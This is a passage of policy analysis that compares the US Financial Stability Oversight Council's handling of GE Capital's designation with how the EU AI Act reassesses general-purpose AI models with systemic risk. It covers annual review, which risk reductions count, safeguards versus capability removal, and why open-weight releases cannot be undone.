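The Council must review every designation at least once a year, even if the company doesn't ask, whereas under Article 52(5) of the AI Act the developer has to request a reassessment. An automatic yearly review would suit AI models because their position relative to the leading models can change within months.

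### Which changes should count

The Financial Stability Oversight Council gave GE Capital credit for reducing its own risk, mostly through changes that were not safeguards, such as selling a bank, which made the company smaller. The European Commission refuses to consider safeguards in a rebuttal, but its approach is closer to the Council's than this suggests, because a developer can still raise a similar change, such as removing dangerous knowledge to make a model less capable.

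General Electric's guarantee was more like a safeguard, because it left GE Capital's debts in place but committed General Electric to paying them if GE Capital did not. The Council counted the guarantee as a substantial improvement but acknowledged that it would be less reassuring if General Electric got into trouble at the same time as GE Capital. The Commission would give an AI developer no credit for a comparable promise to block dangerous requests.

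The Council's approach has the advantage of rewarding companies for becoming safer, but GE Capital is weak evidence that the reward works. Escaping supervision was not among the four main reasons it gave for leaving certain businesses, which included good market conditions and the higher value of some assets to other owners.

Leniency was also less risky for the Council because a financial firm can't easily reverse such changes unnoticed. GE Capital would have needed time to return to its old scale of borrowing and lending, the growth would have appeared in its accounts, and the Council could have designated it again. A developer can switch off a filter in an afternoon without outsiders noticing, so the Commission has good reason to be stricter.

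The comparison fails completely once a developer has published a model's weights. GE Capital could eliminate the risk of its commercial paper spreading losses by repaying it, but a developer can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded. To get credit for removing a dangerous ability from an open model, a developer has to remove it and let evaluators check the result before releasing the model.
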